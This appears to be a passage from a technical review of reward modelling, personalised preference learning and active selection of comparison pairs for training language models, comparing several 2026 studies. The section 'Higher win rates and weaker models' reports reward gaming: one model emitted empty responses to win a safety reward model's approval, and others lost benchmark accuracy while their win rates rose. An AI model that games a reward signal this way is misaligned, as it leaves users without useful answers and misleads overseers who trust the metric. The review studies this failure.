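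Real people found many of the disagreement questions impossible to answer because the two clips looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let them skip such questions and mixed in more random ones. Four people then gave 48 answers each to teach a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, and all four got better results than with PEBBLE. When policies trained in simulation were run on a physical arm, the hand stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. Neither method met the researchers' standard for success of 2.5 cm.

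None of these tests involved a task very different from the earlier ones. The six new Meta-World tasks used the same arm and similar objects. In another test, a simulated robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second, in the middle of the range covered by its pretraining on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. The robot learned this from about 100 answers, while PEBBLE was still well behind after 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better for a task far outside the pretraining data, but they did not test this.

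They did see a mild case of the problem when people taught the robot to close a door. The pretrained reward favoured reaching for the handle first, although slamming the arm into the door also works. PEBBLE started without this bias and made real progress on the task, though it had failed completely at closing a window. A prior learned from other tasks can therefore mislead a program, just as one learned from poor demonstrations can.

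### Placing a person among other people

The same idea works with people in place of tasks. Most personal reward models for language give every person the same basis functions and a separate set of weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

This is the reward that person u would give to response y to prompt x. The basis φ is a short list of reward functions learned from many people's comparisons, and w_u contains person u's weights on them. The formula is the same as for the coffee mug, except that the features are learned in training rather than chosen by a designer.

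A few answers can be enough when a new person adds few unknown numbers. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by 4,096 features from inside a language model, so a separate linear reward for each person would have 4,096 unknown weights. Fifty comparisons can constrain at most 50 combinations of those weights, and at least 4,046 directions stay as the prior set them. If each person's reward is instead a weighted sum of two shared basis functions, other people's data determine the 8,192 numbers that define the functions, and a new person adds only two weights. *PerSPL* also requires these weights to be positive and add up to one, which leaves one number to learn, the person's position on a line between the two reward functions.

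However, the program cannot learn a preference outside the basis. If the two basis functions score brevity and friendliness, for example, it cannot learn that a new user cares whether a response cites its sources.

| Response | Brevity | Friendliness | Cites sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |

Every pair of weights gives A and B the same score, even if the user has picked the sourced response a hundred times. Unlike the dish robot's answers, these choices contain the missing information, but no pair of weights can represent it. If sourced responses also tend to be longer, the program will put a negative weight on brevity and start recommending padded text.

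Requiring positive weights also limits which preferences the program can represent. If every basis function scores A above B, so does every mixture of them, and the program will predict that everyone prefers A, even people who prefer B.

### Fitting a new person

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) apply meta-learning by treating each person in the training data as a task. Their method, meta reward modelling, adjusts the weights using a tenth of that person's answers, checks the result on the rest, and then improves both the basis and the shared starting weights. People whose answers it predicts badly count for more in this step, so that the majority does not dominate. For a new person, only the weights change. Cai and colleagues used two basis functions and found that adding more made no noticeable difference.

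Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, replace this fitting with a network that reads the answers. It turns each one into a bell curve over a space of possible tastes, then combines the curves so that the narrower ones count for more:

centre for the person = Σ(centreᵢ / spreadᵢ²) / Σ(1 / spreadᵢ²)

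Each basis function has a bell curve in the same space as the person's curve, and the closer the two curves are, the larger the person's weight on that function. Once the language model has processed the answers, calculating the weights takes under a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that fit them step by step. The spread of the person's curve shows how uncertain the estimate is. However, this spread shrinks with every answer, even if the answers contradict each other, because its formula includes the spreads of the separate curves but not the distances between them.

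When answers are scarce, Xu and colleagues also train on responses that nobody has compared. Their program predicts which of these a given person would like and trains on its high-confidence predictions. This requires scores that mean the same thing across prompts, which comparisons do not provide. A reward model might score two responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two responses to another at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. The method therefore adds a penalty that pulls each pair's average score towards zero, which turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

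Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, do without a basis and change part of the language model itself, a technique known as test-time training. For each comparison, their program updates a table of weights W inside the network:

new W = W + η × v × (chosen − rejected)ᵀ

Each chosen or rejected response is represented by a list of numbers from inside the network, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is a step size. After the update, a new response scores higher the more it resembles the responses the person chose and the less it resembles the ones they rejected.

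| Method | What changes for a new person | Comparisons from a new person | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reward modelling (Cai and colleagues) | 2 weights | 50, or those in about three conversations | Unseen people, reported separately |
| Variational reward factorisation (Lee and colleagues) | 8 to 12 weights | 9 or 10 on average, or 50 | Unseen people, reported separately |
| Semi-supervised learning (Xu and colleagues) | 2 to 5 weights | 9 to 12, or 50 | Unseen people, reported separately |
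| Test-time training (Wang and colleagues) | Weights in every sixth layer | 4 | Known types of user in two datasets; 100 known and 20 unseen users in a third |

The researchers tested all four methods on unseen prompts, but no one kept whole topics out of the training data. None of the programs chose its questions, though Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both suggest adding active selection later.

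### How much personal weights add

Three of the papers use TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted new people's choices after 50 answers from each person, alongside the accuracy of a single reward model for everyone. The training data contained 150 comparisons from each of 20 other people.

| Researchers | One reward for everyone | Personal rewards |
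|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 65.2% | 70.3% |

The shared rewards' scores differ by up to eight points, more than personal weights add in any row, so comparing methods across papers is not very informative. Lee and colleagues used a language model less than a tenth the size of the others. Cai and colleagues got their best figure by using a newer underlying reward model for the personal weights than for the shared reward. When both used the same model, personal weights gave 69.5%, a gain of 1.3 points. Xu and colleagues' method gained five points over the shared reward in the last row, but only 0.7 points over the 69.6% they got by running meta reward modelling on their version of the data.

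The unlabelled responses may have contributed even less. When Xu and colleagues left them out, accuracy for new people was still 70.3%. In their four ablation settings, using these responses raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for people in the training data but by at most 0.6 points for new people. The benefit also depended on which language models produced the responses. In a test with a fifth of the labels deliberately wrong, unlabelled responses raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points when they came from the same models as the labelled ones, and by 0.7 points when they came from others.

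Results are similar on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored language models' replies. Cai and colleagues predicted 64.9% of new people's choices with personal weights and 64.2% with a shared reward, using the same underlying reward model for both. Lee and colleagues got 61.6% and 60.2%. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts, Xu and colleagues got 81.0% and 78.1% after 12 answers per person, but they tested on only 19 new people. For real people, a handful of answers usually improves predictions by one to three points. None of these studies measured how often a person would give the same answer twice, so it is hard to tell how much more predictions could improve.

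The methods look much better when tested on simulated people. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a random mixture of ten existing reward models, which is the form that a shared basis assumes. In the version with the most varied tastes, Lee and colleagues predicted 95.1% of new users' choices from nine answers. But they built each comparison from the best and worst of eight responses, which made most choices easy, and a single reward shared by all users already predicted 90.5%.

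Results on the same dataset can also differ widely. On PersonalLLM, meta reward modelling was right 92% of the time in Xu and colleagues' test and 58% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test, which used a much smaller language model and four answers instead of nine. A reward shared by all users was right 89% of the time in the first test and 49% in the second. Users therefore agree on most of the choices in the first test, so a method can score well on it while learning little about any individual user.

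Cai and colleagues also found that on PRISM, their method was only about 38% accurate for the tenth of people it served worst, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is weak evidence that some people's tastes are harder to learn, because picking out the worst tenth after the test exaggerates the problem. If the model were right 65% of the time for everybody and each person's test contained nine comparisons, about as many as in the version of PRISM that Lee and colleagues used, luck alone would put the bottom tenth at about 37%.

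More answers from the same person may not help much. Xu and colleagues tested this with HelpSteer2, in which human raters scored responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The simulated users differed only in how much they cared about each quality and never made mistakes. Raising the number of answers from 10 to 50 increased accuracy for new users only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Five weights describe these users completely, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the basis, which cannot judge the five qualities well enough from the text. Asking the new user better questions would not fix that either.

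### Taste or topic

A personal reward should predict a person's preferences even on subjects they were not asked about. Someone who picked the shorter reply to ten questions about cooking may want short replies to everything, or only to questions about cooking. To check whether the reward generalises, a researcher would have to collect each person's choices on some topics and test the reward on their choices on others, using people who were not in the training data.

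The existing tests come from the same sources as the training data. In PRISM, half of each person's conversations are for fitting and the other half for testing. People tend to return to their own interests, so a reward that learned those interests instead of the person's taste could still do well on the test half.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this confusion when they personalised a reward model in the simplest way, by putting a person's past comparisons into the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on past comparisons, keeping only swaps that should reverse the user's choice on the test question. The model changed its prediction in only 14% of the cases it had originally got right, compared with 78% for their own method.

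The model did use the past comparisons. In one dataset, it predicted 97% of the training answers with them and 48% without them, but on new prompts it was right only 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had been asked. Their set-up would have made this easy, because each training example came with four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100. That allows about 3.9 million combinations for some 7,500 examples, so the questions alone could almost identify the example, and the model could memorise its answer. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels raised accuracy slightly on one dataset and lowered it on another.

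Their own method is less exposed to this problem because it subtracts the rejected response from the chosen one. Both responses answer the same prompt, so much of what they share, including the topic, should cancel out, as the mug's uprightness did. Even so, accuracy on new prompts was only 75% in the dataset with two types of user, where four answers should usually be enough to learn whether a user prefers helpful or honest responses. As with HelpSteer2, much of the difficulty may lie in judging the responses rather than the user.

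Another way to keep topics from distorting the estimate is to ask everyone the same questions. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, use a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, so any difference between two people's rewards has to come from their answers. The method borrows from a language model's general knowledge instead of from other people:

1. A large language model reads the questions and the possible responses, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as how humorous they are.
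2. A smaller model scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5.
3. The program fits 20 weights to one person's choices.

The researchers tested this on two questionnaires, with a large language model playing the users. In one, ten fantasy characters choose between three actions in each situation. In the other, eight users with different tastes in style choose between four explanations. Picking one of four options can give up to two bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two. On held-out questions, FaST predicted 69% of the characters' choices after 64 answers per character, and 75% of the users' choices after 50 answers per user. A reward model with all its weights retrained for each user predicted 64% and 72%. On the second questionnaire, FaST did about as well with only 16 answers per user.

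The weights can also lead to behaviour that was not among the questionnaire's options. One character, a half-orc barbarian named Grog, prefers blunt and aggressive action, but the options were mostly too polite. A language model rated how well actions suited the characters, and the ones picked for Grog averaged 2.9 out of 5. Thonet and colleagues then trained a language model on Grog's learned reward, and the actions it wrote scored 3.3. Training had taken the preference shown in Grog's choices further than any of the options did. The same kind of extrapolation pushed the feeding robot's spoon behind the head, but here the result suited the user better.

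A gap in a shared questionnaire also affects everyone who fills it in. If none of the responses cites a source, for example, the language model is unlikely to propose citations as a feature, and no one's reward will include them. The tests do not show how the weights would work on other subjects, because the held-out questions came from the same two sets as the others.

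## Whether question selection still pays with language models

A program that trains a language model can generate any number of responses to a prompt and ask about any two of them. Three studies from 2026 tested whether choosing these pairs carefully saves labels, and their results conflict. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, needed as little as a sixth of the labels to match or beat fixed ways of pairing responses. Oh, Lee and colleagues, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain over random pairs, and each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long.

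| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Tulu 3, 8 billion | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Responses to choose from | 16 from the current model | One from each of 30 models | Several from the current model |
| Selection rule | The pair an ensemble disagrees about most | A pair with a large predicted gap in quality | Prompts with varied responses, then pairs with a large gap by the model's own estimate |
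| Main baseline | Random pairs from the starting model, collected before training | Random pairs and other fixed rules, from the same 30 models | Random pairs from the current model |
| Source of labels | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen3 235B, a large language model | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
| Test | Win rate on 1,000 new prompts | Four benchmarks, plus a separate test of reward models | Win rate and seven benchmarks |

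Models supplied all the labels, so none of the studies measured how many human answers question selection saves. Asghari et al. and Oh et al. each used the same judge for the labels and for the win rate, which is roughly how often the judge prefers the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods.

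| Method | When it collects labels | Which two responses it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | All before training | Two random ones from the starting model |
| Periodic | In blocks of 25,600, retraining after each block | Two random ones from the latest model |
| Online | In batches of 64, with a small update after each batch | Two random ones out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed | As in the online method | The most informative two out of 16 from the current model |

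The information-directed method's tenfold saving is relative to the offline method, so it includes the benefit of training online. That benefit depended on an "affirmative nudge", a small constant added to the training signal so that it encourages responses slightly more than it discourages them. The nudge prevented a problem with earlier online methods, which improved for a while and then got much worse.

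The difference between the last two rows is the effect of choosing questions. The program chooses them using 100 small networks, each of which predicts how likely the judge is to prefer one response to the other. It asks about the pair for which these predictions vary most. For the four queries used earlier to compare information gain with volume removal, the variances are 0.20, 0, 0 and 0.04, so this rule ranks them in the same order as information gain. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

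The information-directed method also had a larger output layer in its reward model, but this change did not improve the other methods, so the comparison between the last two rows is fairly clean. The information-directed method performed best of the four, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and choosing questions each bring "enormous gains". However, they quantify only the combined gain, so it is unclear how many of the 180,000 saved labels are due to better questions.

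They also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation, since they had only 200,000 training prompts. They fitted a curve to the win rate of each method after n labels:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The numbers a and b differ between methods. A tenfold saving at 20,000 chosen labels means that they replace 200,000 ordinary ones. A 1,000-fold saving at a million means that they replace a billion, so 50 times as many chosen labels must replace 5,000 times as many ordinary ones. This requires the offline curve to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

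Each label also has more influence in this set-up than it would as a single training example. Once the reward model has learned from a batch, it scores 16 responses to each prompt, and the language model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones without any new labels. Singhal and Huang (2026) go further in *AERO*, where the program labels a pair itself instead of asking if the members of an ensemble agree closely enough. They report competitive results with fewer labels than other online methods, including ones that choose their questions.

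### Near-ties or clear winners

Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth asking about. A survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes methods that select pairs with a clear winner from methods that select pairs where the preference is uncertain. Zhao and Jun ask mostly about near-ties because they aim to rank every pair correctly. Melikidze and colleagues prefer pairs with a clear winner, building on the "delta learning hypothesis" that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

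They compared the two approaches by treating the choice of responses as a dueling bandit problem. In this kind of problem, a program repeatedly picks two options and learns which one wins, usually with the aim of finding the best options while wasting few picks on bad ones. An ensemble of 20 small networks gives each response an estimated score and a plausible range. Suppose there are four responses, with these invented values:

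| Response | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| D | 2.0 | 0 to 4 |

The next table shows which pair each rule would choose and the results of the experiment. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the gap is the average difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model.

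| Rule | What it looks for | Pair in the example | Gap in judge's scores | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Any | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The least certain outcome | C and D | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | Usually A and B | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice and its strongest rival | A and B | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
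| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | Most often A and C | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | A and D | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The fine-tuned models learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without a separate reward model. Their gains are averages over four benchmarks. Three test mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, and in the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges the responses. AlpacaEval 2 has the largest effect on the average, but without it double reversed Thompson sampling still gains more than twice as much as random pairs.

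The two rules meant to select strong responses did so, but the model learned little from comparisons between two excellent responses. InfoMax instead mostly selected responses from small, erratic models, because their quality was hardest to predict. The responses that won its comparisons scored only 3.7 on average, barely more than the 3.6 average for responses that lost under random selection.

Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by the two large-gap rules were better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs, so the rules needed at most one-sixth as many labels. Both rules also gave more than twice the gain of random selection on three other collections of prompts. They reduced only the number of labels, since all 30 models still had to respond to every prompt.

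### Data for fine-tuning and data for reward models

The best pairs for fine-tuning a model are not always the best for training a reward model. InfoMax was among the worst rules for fine-tuning but slightly better than random selection for reward models, though within the researchers' margin of error. The DeltaQwen method always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's response is better. It had the highest gain of any method for fine-tuning, at 13.7 points, but by far the lowest for reward models, at 10.0.

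DeltaQwen uses no labels, so a program may not need to ask any questions if the aim is only to fine-tune a model with DPO on familiar kinds of prompt. But training a reward model requires more variety than two models can provide.

The large-gap rules did well on both tests, but the evidence is weaker for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of their active methods separately for each use, so the two gains in a row of the table may not come from the same dataset. When they ran the two large-gap rules five times each, the average gains for fine-tuning were still 11.4 and 10.1 points. The average gains for reward models fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from a single run with random pairs. Choosing pairs also saved fewer labels for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

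Similarly, a Skywork reward model scored 84% on the reward-model benchmark, compared with 74% for the Qwen judge. But when the researchers used the Skywork model's scores as labels in early experiments, the fine-tuned models were much worse.

Changing the training algorithm also reduced the benefit of selection. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs led to gains of 12.3 and 16.6 points, compared with 15.8 and 18.1 for double reversed Thompson sampling. Separate runs typically differed by 1 to 1.5 points. Most of the difference in final quality disappeared, but choosing pairs still required fewer labels, since random selection needed the whole dataset to get this close.

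### Random pairs from the model itself

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with an existing rule called active preference learning. The program generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which here means that the model gave its own responses a low probability on average. From these prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward:

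implicit reward = β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Before training, the model and its starting point are identical, so every gap is zero. Later, a large gap means that a pair's relative probability has already changed a lot. The rule therefore does not directly measure what the program does not know about the judge's preferences. *CoAct* (2026) attributes nearly the opposite rule to the same original paper, one that selects the pairs on which the model's preference is least certain. Test results for one method called "active preference learning" may therefore not apply to others with that name.

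The tests used 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of goal, model and judge, and the active rule had the higher rate in the other 10. Random pairs had the higher rate in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, sometimes by a wide margin. When GPT-5-mini judged the harmlessness of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with the active rule.

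Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. The difference matters most when labels are quick to collect. Labelling 64 pairs per cycle at a minute each would take people over an hour, so three more minutes of computing would hardly matter. But without a consistent benefit, even three minutes would be hard to justify.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

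The choice of baseline explains only part of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues' random baseline also used fresh responses from the current model, so it already had the benefit of online training, which Asghari and colleagues count in their tenfold reduction in data. But Asghari and colleagues still found a gain over random pairs in online training, and Melikidze and colleagues found a large gain using responses that came from other models and did not change during training.

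Better uncertainty estimates don't fully explain the results either. InfoMax and the DeepMind method chose pairs similarly, using an ensemble to find those whose outcome was least certain. Yet InfoMax did worse than random selection in fine-tuning, while the DeepMind method did best of the methods compared in its study. The difference probably comes from how the labels were used. With DPO, the language model trains on the labelled pair itself, so two poor responses are poor training data even if the label is informative. In the DeepMind study, the label improves a reward model, which then selects high- and low-scoring responses to train the language model. The program can therefore ask about uncertain pairs but train on pairs with a large gap in score. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, but the results were not competitive with their online method.

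The variety of responses matters for large-gap rules. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but all their responses to a prompt came from one model, so the responses probably differed little in real quality. The DeepMind study also used responses from one model, which suggests that choosing by uncertainty depends less on a varied pool.

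Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern language models have already learned so much that random pairs are enough to steer them. Model size does not support this, because both studies that found savings trained larger models than Oh and colleagues did. Oh and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters and leave open what happens at 70 billion or more. The prompts are not an obvious explanation either, since Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both used prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset.

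A fourth study falls between these results. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO. Instead of selecting among finished responses, they added a bonus to the training objective that encourages the model to explore kinds of response that past comparisons have covered poorly. The bonus grows with this measure of uncertainty:

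uncertainty = √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

Here ψ is the difference between two responses' features, and the matrix V adds up these differences over all past comparisons. After three rounds, the bonus raised the win rate from 72.5% to 74.1% on prompts like those in training and from 91.2% to 92.8% on general prompts. It also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.1 to 41.6. So exploration can help even without a separate reward model, but the gains in win rate were small. The study compared results after the same number of training rounds and did not measure how many labels exploration saves.

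No study varied just one of these factors while comparing chosen pairs with random ones, so the explanations remain tentative. The most direct test would be to repeat Oh and colleagues' experiments with an ensemble reward model, changing nothing else.

### Higher win rates and weaker models

A model's win rate can rise while its responses get much worse, which is a form of reward misidentification. In one run by Oh and colleagues, the Gemma-2B model learned from Beaver, a reward model for safety. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response cannot contain anything harmful, which may be why Beaver preferred it. Another model, trained with a weak reward model called DeBERTa, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

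The damage can also go unnoticed if only the win rate is measured. With random pairs and DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness, but its average accuracy on the seven general benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. With the active rule, the win rate was 97% and accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

Gemma-2B is the clearest case in which active selection seemed to prevent a collapse. The table shows its harmlessness results, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations.

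| Judge | Selection | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Random | 55% | −9.6 ± 15.9 points |
| Beaver | Active | 76% | +0.1 ± 0.4 points |
| DeBERTa | Random | 79% | −12.4 ± 14.1 points |
| DeBERTa | Active | 97% | −0.4 ± 0.8 points |

The large standard deviations suggest that, with each judge, one in three runs with random pairs collapsed, losing about 28 points, while the others lost much less. This is weak evidence that the active rule is safer. In the instruction-following tests, the active rule collapsed when Llama-3.2-3B learned from DeBERTa, losing 9.4 points on average, while random pairs gained 1.1. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random pairs and in three with the active rule, including two where it did so with both.

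Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models and that the benefit shrinks with stronger ones, but their results do not show a clear trend. Llama-3.2-3B is larger than Gemma-2B but had a similar problem on harmlessness with DeBERTa, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with the active rule.

Melikidze and colleagues found that question selection can protect a model's general abilities or severely damage them, depending on the selection rule. With IPO, training on random pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 41.5 points but lowered the instruction-following score by 9.9. Double reversed Thompson sampling raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 44.1 points and the instruction-following score by 3.0. InfoMax reduced the model's mathematics score from 76% to almost zero.

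Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of the same conflict. Over three rounds of ordinary online DPO, the win rate rose while accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 32.4% to 31.2%. With the exploration bonus, accuracy ended at 32.5%, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) selects comparisons that improve alignment while limiting how much general ability the model loses.

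### New prompts and the same judge

The DeepMind result shows that the saving extends to new prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection, and the judge that supplied the labels also scored the answers. Asghari and colleagues did not test whether the model lost other abilities or whether a different judge would agree.

Melikidze and colleagues provide better evidence of generalisation, because their benchmarks were separate from the training prompts and some have objectively correct answers. Pairs chosen by the large-gap rules led to higher scores in mathematics and truthfulness than random pairs did, so the gain in data efficiency did not make the model narrower on those tests. However, the labels came from a single language model, which agreed with people only 63% of the time on responses that people had also compared.

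Zhang and colleagues measured whether exploration made the comparisons narrower. They represented each response as 512 numbers from inside the language model and calculated how evenly the differences between compared responses were spread across these dimensions. The effective number of dimensions was 81% of the maximum with the exploration bonus and 73% without it. They also trained a model to write programs, using test results instead of a judge's preferences. The model solved 18.8% of new medium-difficulty programming problems when trained with the bonus and 14.5% when trained without it.
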